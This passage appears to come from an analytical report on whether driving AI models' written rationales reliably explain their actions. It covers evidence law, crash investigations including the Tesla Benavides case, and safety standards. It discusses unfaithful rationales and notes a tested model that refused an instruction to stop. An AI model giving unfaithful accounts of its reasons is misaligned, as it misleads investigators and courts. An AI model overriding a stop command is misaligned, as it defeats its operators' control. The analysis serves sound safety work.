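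A rationale and a recorder's list of detected objects could be like those two cameras. Suppose the images are dark and investigators put the chance that a pedestrian was there at 30%. The object list includes a pedestrian, with a ratio of 4, and the rationale mentions one, with a ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 12, which raises the probability to 84%. But if both outputs come from the same network, it can mistake a lamppost for a person and the error can appear in both. If the rationale only repeats what is in the list, the correct ratio is 4 and the probability is 63%. A separate detector would be better, though glare could still mislead both systems if they share a camera.

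Alpamayo's rationale and trajectory both depend on the same language model, so a sentence about braking and a plan to brake are not two independent signs of a pedestrian. Treating repeated rationales as independent would be an even bigger mistake. A model that generates ten rationales a second might mention the pedestrian twenty times in two seconds. Multiplying twenty likelihood ratios of 3 gives about 3.5 billion, which is far too high for twenty sentences based on nearly identical images.

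Even a well-measured ratio may not apply to a crash, because the data come from ordinary drives and simulators. Under the Regulator's guidance, experts should judge how relevant their data are to the case. Crashes often happen because of darkness, an odd object or a road user doing something unexpected, and a model with a 20% rate of false mentions overall might have a 50% rate in those conditions. The ratio could also understate the rationale's value as evidence, since language models seem to rely more on their written reasoning when a task is hard.

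Selective disclosure can remove almost all of a rationale's value as evidence. Suppose a manufacturer reruns the model with different random seeds and submits one rationale that mentions the pedestrian. If the runs are independent and the assumed rates hold, at least one of five runs will mention her 99% of the time when she was the cause and 67% of the time when she wasn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5 with five runs and to 1.01 with twenty. The Forensic Science Regulator gives a similar warning about laboratories that receive only some of the traces from a scene. Rationales stored before the crash avoid the problem only if the manufacturer hands over all of them.

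A rationale requested after a crash can be weak evidence because the footage may suggest the answer. If an engineer shows the model footage of the car braking in front of a pedestrian and asks why the car braked, the pedestrian is the obvious answer, whether or not she caused the network to brake. If the model names her 95% of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the answer gives investigators no reason to change their minds, though it may well be correct.

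### How well do people explain themselves?

Investigators already hear fluent explanations that may be wrong when they interview drivers. According to NHTSA's *Toyota EDR data from field inspections*, the agency used to rely on physical evidence, service records and testimony when it inspected cars that had reportedly accelerated on their own. In 2010 it also used recorder data to inspect 58 such crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration* (2010) reported that 35 of the 58 recorders showed no braking before impact. In a separate case that NHTSA reviewed, a driver believed she was braking hard, but the recorder showed the accelerator fully down and the brake unused.

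Investigators can use a vehicle's recorder to correct a driver's account of which pedals they pressed, but not their account of why. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their own behaviour mostly don't observe the mental process behind it, and instead pick a cause that seems plausible. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

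Another of their experiments is closer to the case of driving models. Students read an extract from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Both groups were equally affected, but those who read the description said it had increased the extract's emotional impact. Those who hadn't read it predicted that it would have increased the impact. Their predictions closely matched the mistaken reports, so students explaining their own reactions did no better than students guessing.

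Alpamayo learned to write rationales from labels that are outsiders' guesses of this kind. Nisbett and Wilson expected such explanations to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A pedestrian at a crosswalk is both, so a model that named plausible causes would often be right about her. But it would name her just as often when the car had slowed for something else, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, as it is for the model that always writes "left".

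Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Later work has found introspection to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and the weights implied by the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid for accuracy, did worse. The people choosing therefore seem to have known something about their reasons that their behaviour didn't reveal. Still, only 35% to 47% correctly identified their whole method of choosing, and the researchers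 had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, an instruction drivers don't get before a crash.

A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Even if this defence of introspection succeeds, it doesn't help an investigator much, because they want to know the causes.

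The observer test that Morris and colleagues used would also work on driving models. Researchers could give a second model only the footage and the car's motion, and ask it why the car braked. If it identified the tested cause as often as the driving model's own rationales did, those rationales would add nothing to the footage.

A driving model's reliability is easier to test than a person's. Accuracy in the human studies ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained the difference, so an investigator can't tell how accurate a particular driver is likely to be. Engineers can run one version of a driving model on thousands of scenes and measure its reliability directly. But every car with that version has the same strengths and weaknesses, so two cars that give the same reason may be repeating one mistake, which makes their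 agreement weaker corroboration than agreement between two drivers questioned separately.

Investigators can also replay the crash with the pedestrian removed from the images. Suppose the braking disappears 90% of the time if she was its cause, and 5% of the time if she wasn't, because of flaws in the edited images. If the braking disappears, the likelihood ratio is 18, and that result alone would raise an investigator's confidence that she was the cause from 30% to 89%, compared with 56% for the rationale alone. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, together they would raise it to 96%.

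## Would a court admit a rationale?

The NTSB can read any rationale it obtains and decide how far to trust it. In a US lawsuit, a judge first decides whether the jury may see the rationale, and the NTSB's opinion of it is usually inadmissible. Federal law (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)) bars the use of an NTSB report in damages suits over the accident it covers. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the Board's final report, which contains the analysis and probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports.

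In the earlier crosswalk example, a jury could therefore learn from a factual report that the model generated "keep speed since the pedestrian is yielding", but it could not learn from the final report that the NTSB had tested and rejected this reason. The two sides would have to obtain the recordings and the model, and pay their own experts to repeat the tests.

### How the data reached court in Benavides v. Tesla

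Obtaining the recordings can take years. On April 25, 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was at least partly engaged.

After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can turn it into a video of what the system detected and commanded. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data and the video in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its indexes, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida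 Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, credit a self-described hacker working for the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to delete the data, and asked the court to enter judgment against Tesla or treat the defect as proven. Judge Beth Bloom refused. She found that Tesla had been negligent but had not deliberately withheld the data, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Another Florida judge was harsher in a separate wrongful-death case that October, finding that Tesla "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two court orders, according to Electrek.

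The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists what the car had detected, including a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV. The car neither warned McGee nor braked. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot aborted without giving a cause. A faithful rationale would have explained why, but the plaintiffs won without one. They could use what the car detected and failed to do to argue that its design was defective.

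Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported, but let a jury decide whether the design and warnings were defective. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. CBT News reported a total award of $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief asking that court to vacate the verdict.

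The case also shows a limit of the ban on NTSB reports. Bloom's summary of the facts includes recommendations that the NTSB made after an earlier Tesla crash. The statute doesn't clearly forbid this, because the lawsuit was about a different crash. So if the NTSB found a model's rationales unreliable, the finding might help someone suing over a crash of another car that runs the same model.

### From relevance to reliability

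Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough, so a mention of the pedestrian would be relevant with a ratio of 3 or 1.2. A judge could reasonably reject Alpamayo 1.5's "nudge left" as evidence of direction, because its measured ratio of 0.85 is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

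A judge can still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. A fluent rationale with a ratio of 1.2 is an obvious candidate for exclusion because jurors may mistake it for a confession.

The party offering a rationale must also authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim. The threshold is low. If they claim only that this version of the model generated these words two seconds before the crash, a log and a technician's testimony should be enough, and Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate instead of the testimony. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that the process or system "produces an accurate result". A party can easily show that the recorder copied the text accurately, but would need counterfactual tests to show that the text accurately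 states why the car kept its speed.

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay, although a pin that a person had placed and labelled would have been. By the same reasoning, a model's rationale that the car "kept going because she was yielding" isn't hearsay, although a bystander's note saying so normally would be. People wrote some of the sentences the model trained on, but those sentences described other drives, not this crash.

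Reliability is the hardest requirement. Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the expert is qualified, uses a reliable method and will help the jury. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five things for judges to consider about a method. If the method is reading the cause of a manoeuvre from a rationale, they look like this:

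| Daubert factor | How rationales fare |
|---|---|
| Can experts test the method, and have they? | Yes, by editing rationales and scenes, though on ordinary drives and in simulators |
| Peer review and publication | Researchers have published several tests, with conflicting interpretations |
| Known or potential error rate | Unknown for stated causes. For objects, one test of Alpamayo-R1 found inventions in 8.9% of outputs |
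| Standards that control the method | The crash-recorder rules set none for generating, storing or testing rationales |
| General acceptance | Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning explains a model's output at all |

A court would probably exclude the testimony of an expert who relied on the rationale alone. The 8.9% figure doesn't help much, because it is the rate of invented objects and the court would need the rate of false causes.

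An expert who replayed the crash with the pedestrian edited out would be in a much stronger position, and could present the rationale as the reason for running the test. The judge wouldn't have to find the expert's conclusion persuasive to admit it. Bloom's order notes that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the usual ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

Replays would also cause disputes. In Benavides, the plaintiffs tried to exclude crash tests by Tesla's expert, arguing that the conditions weren't substantially similar to those of the crash. Tesla answered that only the third phase of testing was meant to recreate the crash, so the first two only had to be relevant. The court granted the plaintiffs' motion in part. A party that replays the original images through the same model version can fairly call the result a recreation. If it edits the images, it should present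 the result as an experiment about causes and show that the edit changed nothing else that mattered.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, but a party might offer an AI system's output without one, for instance through a technician who ran the system without knowing how it works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to cover such cases. The first version, which covered all "machine-generated" evidence, was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially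 in criminal cases.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover products of artificial intelligence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to them. The party offering one would have to give notice and show that the output:

- will help the jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

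This would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate.

A driving model fits the draft's definition of artificial intelligence, which includes systems that make decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Whether the rule would cover the model's rationales depends on which human witness a judge compares them to. A driver who testifies "I slowed down for the pedestrian" is an ordinary witness, so Rule 702 doesn't apply, but an engineer who testifies that the software slowed down for the pedestrian is giving an expert opinion. The engineer is the better comparison, because a claim about what caused a network's output is technical, even if it sounds like something a driver would say.

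The draft's explanatory note would be hard for rationales to satisfy. It directs judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. A carmaker's distilled model could fail the last test if it is kept private. The note adds that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable unless validation studies show a low error rate. A manufacturer couldn't use the rationale as that explanation, because the rationale is the output whose reliability is in question.

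None of this is law. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment and to consult technology experts first. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

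### Should machines face credibility tests of their own?

In "Machine Testimony", an influential 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth argues that some machines produce claims that a jury must either believe or disbelieve, rather than just helping a human witness. Those claims can be false, ambiguous or wrongly computed for reasons hidden inside the machine. Courts test human witnesses by putting them under oath and cross-examining them, but neither method works on a machine, and authentication doesn't test a machine's claims thoroughly enough.

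Roth therefore proposes tests designed for machines. Opponents should be able to examine a system before trial and run it on inputs they choose. They should also receive its earlier outputs, so they can point out inconsistencies, and should sometimes be able to question its designers. Courts could also warn juries about particular kinds of error or require corroboration.

These tests suit rationales well because a model's rationale can change with the random seed. A lawyer with access to the model might be able to show a jury five different reasons for one manoeuvre, much as they would confront a witness with earlier statements. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth also suggested limiting Rule 707 to "computer-generated conclusions". Critics feared that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without an expert, and Roth answered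 that "the status quo already allows this".

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes an alternative that needs far fewer new rules. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints the abstract of his forthcoming article. Bellin argues that the present rules mostly work because experts already have to show that their AI tools are reliable. He sees a gap when non-expert witnesses repeat an AI system's statements. Hearsay rules already cover witnesses who repeat what another person told them, so Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could then use the existing exceptions to help decide which statements to admit.

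One of those exceptions, though, would admit driving rationales too readily. Under Rule 803(1), courts admit a statement that describes or explains an event if the speaker made it while perceiving the event or immediately afterwards. A rationale generated during the manoeuvre fits that description almost perfectly. The exception exists because a person who speaks that soon has little time to forget or invent anything. But a driving model's rationale may be wrong because the text never depended on what caused the trajectory, and generating it quickly doesn't fix that. Roth's proposal to let opponents run the system would at least expose the problem.

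### Could a manufacturer be held to its model's reason?

Suppose the injured pedestrian's lawyer wants to use the rationale "keep speed since the pedestrian is yielding" against the manufacturer. The lawyer would like to call it an admission by the company, because courts readily admit an opposing party's own statements under Rule 801(d)(2) without asking whether they are reliable.

The rule covers statements by a party, by people it authorised to speak, and by its agents and employees. Software is not a person, so a court would have to stretch the rule to treat a driving model as an employee. A better argument is that the company adopted the rationale, as it would have by copying it into its crash report to NHTSA as the explanation. General marketing is weaker evidence of adoption, because a company that advertises its model's reasoning as auditable hasn't endorsed every sentence the model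 generates. The company would still find it awkward to tell a jury that those sentences mean nothing.

A Canadian tribunal took a broader view of corporate responsibility in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), when it held the airline liable for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a customer about refunds. But the customer had relied on that information, and a pedestrian can't rely on a rationale she never sees.

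Even a genuine admission of this kind is only evidence. Unlike a concession in formal pleadings, it wouldn't stop the manufacturer from running counterfactual tests and arguing that the stated reason was false. The drawback of that defence is that the company would be telling the jury that its car generates false explanations.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU has focused on access to evidence and the burden of proof, leaving most questions of admissibility to national courts. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Cars already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive.

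An injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. It could easily cover stored rationales. Courts may also require evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which might tempt a manufacturer to offer rationales as a readable version of its sensor data. Rationales would be a poor substitute, because a reader couldn't detect an unfaithful one without the data and the model.

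Under the directive, the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. In Benavides, Bloom found that Tesla's failure to find the snapshot was merely negligent, so she declined to treat the defect as proven. The directive's presumption doesn't depend on bad faith, so a company that lost track of its data would have a stronger reason to keep looking for it.

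A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant could cite a rationale such as "keep speed since the pedestrian is yielding" to show that the software probably misjudged the pedestrian. The manufacturer could argue that a car that produces plain-language explanations isn't excessively difficult to understand. A court should reject the manufacturer's argument unless the manufacturer can show that the explanations are faithful.

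### What lawyers need from an explanation

*What to Explain and How?* (Xu, Zhan and Taylor, 2024) reviews 31 studies, 15 of them about the explanations that lawyers need in automated-car cases. Lawyers need to know how the system works and makes decisions, when it might malfunction, what flaws its design has and how it has failed before. They also need a causal link between what the system did and the harm. The explanations should be accurate, faithful to the model's actual reasoning, free of bias and in terms that courts use. The review synthesizes academic literature, so it is weaker evidence of lawyers' priorities than a survey of lawyers with crash cases would be. Still, a one-sentence rationale covers only one decision on one drive and gives no information about design flaws or earlier failures.

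People who handle crash claims put more emphasis on getting the data. In Carrier Management, Mike Nelson, a former trainee claims adjuster, describes two crashes in which both drivers said, in effect, that they had done nothing and the car had gone out of control. The data showed that one driver had held down the accelerator and never braked, while in the other crash the automation had steered the car out of its lane with no input from the driver. Nelson considers access the main obstacle, because manufacturers hold the data and it is still disputed whether they must share it with customers.

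## Can a rationale support a safety case under UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800?

Unlike courts and crash investigators, who examine a single past crash, safety assessors have to judge in advance whether a vehicle will drive acceptably on roads where it has never driven. One accurate rationale is therefore of little use to them. They need to know, for example, whether pedestrians reliably cause the system to slow.

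UL 4600 is a standard for judging the safety case of a whole vehicle, and ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the AI inside it. Some approval rules legally require a safety case, but neither document is itself a law.

### UL 4600

The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023. It added examples for self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), so it does not cover a Level 2 system like the one in the Katy crash.

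UL 4600 leaves the design of the car to the developer, who writes a safety case for it. The standard provides long lists of "prompt elements", which are topics for the case to address. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and UL expects design teams to add any other topics their vehicle needs.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the people who write a UL 4600 safety case also decide what "safe" means, because the standard defines it as having an acceptable remaining risk, as defined by the safety case. A developer could claim only a low crash rate and leave reasons out, but one that claimed its car acts for the right reasons would have to support that claim.

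In Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, says that experts on the development team assess the technical substance of a safety case. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. This division is risky for rationales, because an auditor might find thousands of sensible sentences cited as evidence for a claim about the model's reasons, and leave the team that built the model to judge whether those sentences are faithful.

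The checking continues after deployment, through safety performance indicators. According to slides from the Holmes Safety Association (2020), these should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected.

UL's published scope for UL 4600 doesn't mention explainability. Koopman describes a safety case as "an explanation of how and why an autonomous vehicle is safe", but people write that explanation, and it covers the whole vehicle. The standard requires no particular technology, so a car that generates no text can conform.

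### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) applies to AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds. In February 2026, ISO listed it as due for revision, so its treatment of explainability may change.

Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. Jama Software (2025) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI, including safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis, measures during operation and an assurance argument, which is the AI's part of the safety case.

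For example, a developer might begin by requiring the network to respond to pedestrians 40 metres away at night. The developer would then collect enough night-time footage of pedestrians, train the network, test it on unfamiliar scenes, analyse the failures and keep monitoring the cars in service. The results of each step become evidence in the assurance argument.

The document leaves the content of that argument largely open. According to a passage that Critical Systems Labs reproduces, detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk aren't possible for AI, so the document concentrates on "the principles that support the creation of a project-specific assurance argument".

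ISO/PAS 8800 addresses explainability more explicitly than UL 4600's scope does. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that Annex D lists it among the safety-related properties of AI. The paper also highlights a chain of cause and effect that developers must analyse. A triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness, such as too little training footage with glare. The weakness produces an error, such as a missed pedestrian, which spreads through the system, so the car keeps its speed when it should brake.

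### How NVIDIA's own safety staff scored rationales

*Output Type Before Quality* was written entirely by researchers at NVIDIA, which promotes rationales as support for work under ISO/PAS 8800. The paper derives 19 criteria for evidence from four safety documents and scores six kinds of explanation against them. Each kind gets two points for a criterion if its type of output meets it, one for a partial match and none for a failure.

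Rationales scored 15 of the 38 points, and structural causal models scored 35. A structural causal model is a diagram of arrows between variables, with equations that predict what happens if someone changes one of them, such as the brightness of an image.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between knowing that two things occur together and knowing what would happen if someone changed one of them. A driving model can learn which sentences usually accompany which scenes without anyone having tested a cause. Rationales therefore scored badly as evidence for chains of cause and effect. They did better for run-time monitoring, where they tied with causal models at four points out of six.

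The researchers did all of this scoring themselves, and some of it is debatable. They gave rationales no credit for containing a directed link from cause to effect, although "slow down for the pedestrian" clearly asserts one. Rationales lack proof that the link is real. Raising that score by one step wouldn't change the researchers' verdict that finding hazards requires causal methods. The verdict depends more on their decision to read the standards' causal language in Pearl's strict sense, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

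Replacing a written rationale with a causal diagram doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the diagram can be the right type of evidence and still have the wrong content. When Priyadershi and colleagues fitted a causal model to recorded drives with seven kinds of image degradation, it linked only three of them to changes in the trajectory, though a simple before-and-after comparison showed that all seven had an effect. In another test, inferring the root cause from signals later in the chain gave the right answer 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time.

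### Four jobs for a rationale

Reviewers test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if true. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes generic defeaters for reviewers to adapt. The main defeater for a rationale depends on how the developer uses the rationale.

| Job | Claim it supports | Evidence needed | Main defeater |
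|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the system acts for the right reasons | The car yields because it detects the pedestrian | Tests that change the scene and measure the response | The stated reason didn't cause the action |
| Find hazards and faults during development | Engineers have found the conditions that make the car dangerous | Hazards that other tests confirm, and a count of known hazards the rationales missed | Rationales omit whatever the model failed to register |
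| Warn at run time when rationale and trajectory disagree | The car notices an unreliable plan in time to respond | Detection rate, false-alarm rate and warning time | Both contain the same error, so they agree |
| Sort incidents after deployment | The developer finds and fixes faults that appear in service | Agreement with the causes engineers later confirm | One fault produces many different rationales and looks like several small problems |

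Of these uses, finding hazards is the one where a wrong rationale does the least harm. If a rationale mentions a red light on a road that has none, an engineer can check the footage and replay the scene. A false lead wastes time but doesn't put an unsafe car on the road. The danger is that a developer will treat a lack of suspicious rationales as proof that there are no hazards. The developer could measure that danger by giving a reviewer the rationales from known failures, hiding the outcomes, and counting how many of the failures the reviewer finds.

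A rationale used as a run-time warning has much less room for error. If the model generates "slow down for the pedestrian" but plans to accelerate, a monitor could detect the contradiction and make the car brake. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) discusses written reasoning as this kind of guardrail. But if the model misses the pedestrian altogether, it may generate "keep speed, the road is clear" and plan to keep its speed. The monitor would not intervene because the two outputs agree.

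*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 calls for independent safety mechanisms that detect a sufficient share of faults. A rationale from the network that plans the trajectory isn't independent. Image degradation often changes both the rationale and the trajectory, but in the quarter of NVIDIA's degraded runs where the trajectory moved most, the rationale changed only 48.4% of the time. Those tests also compared each degraded image with a clean copy, which a car in fog doesn't have.

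False alarms would also limit the monitor's usefulness. A car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one plan in a thousand would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If the car braked each time, the braking could cause crashes.

Unfaithful rationales can still be used to sort incidents as long as their errors stay stable. Suppose the share of hard-braking events with a rationale that cites nothing visible in the footage rises from 2% to 6% after a software update. Something has changed, even if none of the rationales is a correct explanation. That share would be a reasonable performance indicator under UL 4600. Engineers would still need to investigate a random sample from every category, including those that look harmless, to learn whether the sorting matches the real causes.

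### A worked argument about pedestrians

The remaining task, showing that the system acts for the right reasons, needs a full argument. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) give a useful example in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They built a safety argument for Talk2Drive, software that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken commands into vehicle controls. They broke the top claim into smaller ones, attached evidence to each and marked several parts as incomplete. Their tests justified this caution, since some models took many seconds to respond and one refused an instruction to stop.

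Suppose a developer makes the claim "the vehicle yields to pedestrians because it detects them", for one model version on city streets in daylight. The figures below are invented. The developer's first argument has three parts:

- The vehicle yields to pedestrians. It yielded in all 3,000 test encounters.
- Detecting the pedestrian is the reason. The rationale cited the pedestrian in 2,900 of those encounters.
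- The rationales are good evidence of the reason, because the model generates them before its trajectory.

The third part is the weak one because the model may mention pedestrians whether or not they affect its driving. This defeater is credible because some models drive much the same when their rationales are altered or removed. Collecting 30,000 encounters instead of 3,000 wouldn't help, since the doubt is about how reliably each rationale shows what affected the driving.

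The word "because" also hides a practical danger. Most of the test encounters took place at crosswalks, so the car might be slowing for the painted stripes. To find out, the developer replays the recorded scenes with one thing changed at a time. Here are possible results for two cars that had identical driving records and identical rationales in the original tests:

| Scene | Car A slows | Car B slows |
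|---|---|---|
| Original, with a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 100% | 100% |
| Pedestrian erased | 2% | 95% |
| Litter bin erased instead | 100% | 100% |
| Crosswalk erased, pedestrian kept | 98% | 20% |

Car A slows for pedestrians and Car B slows for crosswalks. Both would have passed under the original argument, but Car B would be dangerous wherever people cross without a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe. The litter bin is a control because, if erasing it had changed the driving, the editing itself might have caused the other changes.

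The developer of Car A can now rebuild the argument without relying on rationales:

- The vehicle yields to pedestrians. It yielded in all 3,000 encounters.
- Its yielding depends on the pedestrian. It almost always stopped slowing when the pedestrian disappeared, and almost always kept slowing when only the crosswalk did.
- The edits are a fair test. The control edits had no effect, and people checked the images for visible flaws.
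- The tests represent the promised conditions, including adults, children, wheelchair users and people who step out from behind parked cars.

The word "detects" is still slightly too strong, because Car A might slow for any upright object of about a pedestrian's size. The developer could replace the pedestrian with a post and check whether the car still slows, or weaken the claim to "the vehicle's yielding depends on the presence of the pedestrian". The weaker claim is enough for the pedestrian's safety, though a car that brakes for every post would annoy its passengers and might get hit from behind.

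The driving results also need a number. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails to yield less than about once in 1,000 encounters under similar conditions. At that limit, a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day would fail to yield about 1,000 times a day.

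The rebuilt argument would be just as strong without the rationales, but they help the developer build it, partly by suggesting what to test first. Panda and colleagues needed roughly 14 edited images per scene to erase objects one by one. Starting with the object named in the rationale takes one edit per scene, though the developer must also test some unnamed objects to avoid missing Car B's crosswalks. The 100 encounters in which the rationale didn't mention the pedestrian are also worth examining.

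The tests also give the developer a large set of scenes with known causes, which crash investigators lack. The developer can use these scenes to measure a likelihood ratio for this version's rationales. The safety case would then support the rationale rather than rely on it as evidence.

### CARE-Drive

Scene edits show which objects affect a decision, but drivers also weigh considerations such as legality and courtesy. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's decisions respond to such reasons. In its test scenario, a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road and can pass only by crossing a double solid line. In earlier research, most experts on automated vehicles had recommended overtaking if the way was clear, even though it was illegal.

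The researchers gave three versions of GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, an image and a written description of the scene, and asked each to decide whether to overtake. With no further guidance, none overtook in any run. The researchers then added a list of 13 considerations, including safety, efficiency, comfort and fairness, with instructions for weighing them, and the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs. When they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the largest model overtook in all 30 runs and the smallest in only 8.

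They next put an oncoming car in the scene and varied the circumstances across 120 combinations, with 30 runs of the largest model for each. A statistical model of the results gave these chances of overtaking, with one change at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None (oncoming car 1.7 seconds from collision) | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
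| Another vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming car is sensible. The response to a hurried passenger is the opposite of what the researchers expected, and the time spent behind the cyclist had no statistically significant effect. The last row would worry an assessor most, because the permitted length of the explanation had the largest effect even though it has nothing to do with the road. If the explanation has to be short, the chance of overtaking under the fitted equation is only about 4%, even with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away.

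Suryana and colleagues describe the framework as a test of causal influence, but later disclaim any causal conclusion. They could have drawn one, because they controlled the prompt, which makes the jump from 0 to 20 overtakes good evidence that the added reasons changed the decision. The jump isn't evidence that the model's explanations correctly report why it made that decision. The researchers also chose the prompt partly because it made the model agree with the experts, so the agreement can't count as an independent success.

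GPT-4.1 wasn't steering a car from live camera images, and its unrestricted answers took 17 to 20 seconds, so a safety case for a VLA model would need its own version of the experiment. The same design would work well, however. A developer could state in advance how the chance of yielding should change as a pedestrian gets closer or looks away, and then check whether it changes that way. The developer should also vary something irrelevant, as the researchers did with explanation length.

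### Are driving results enough?

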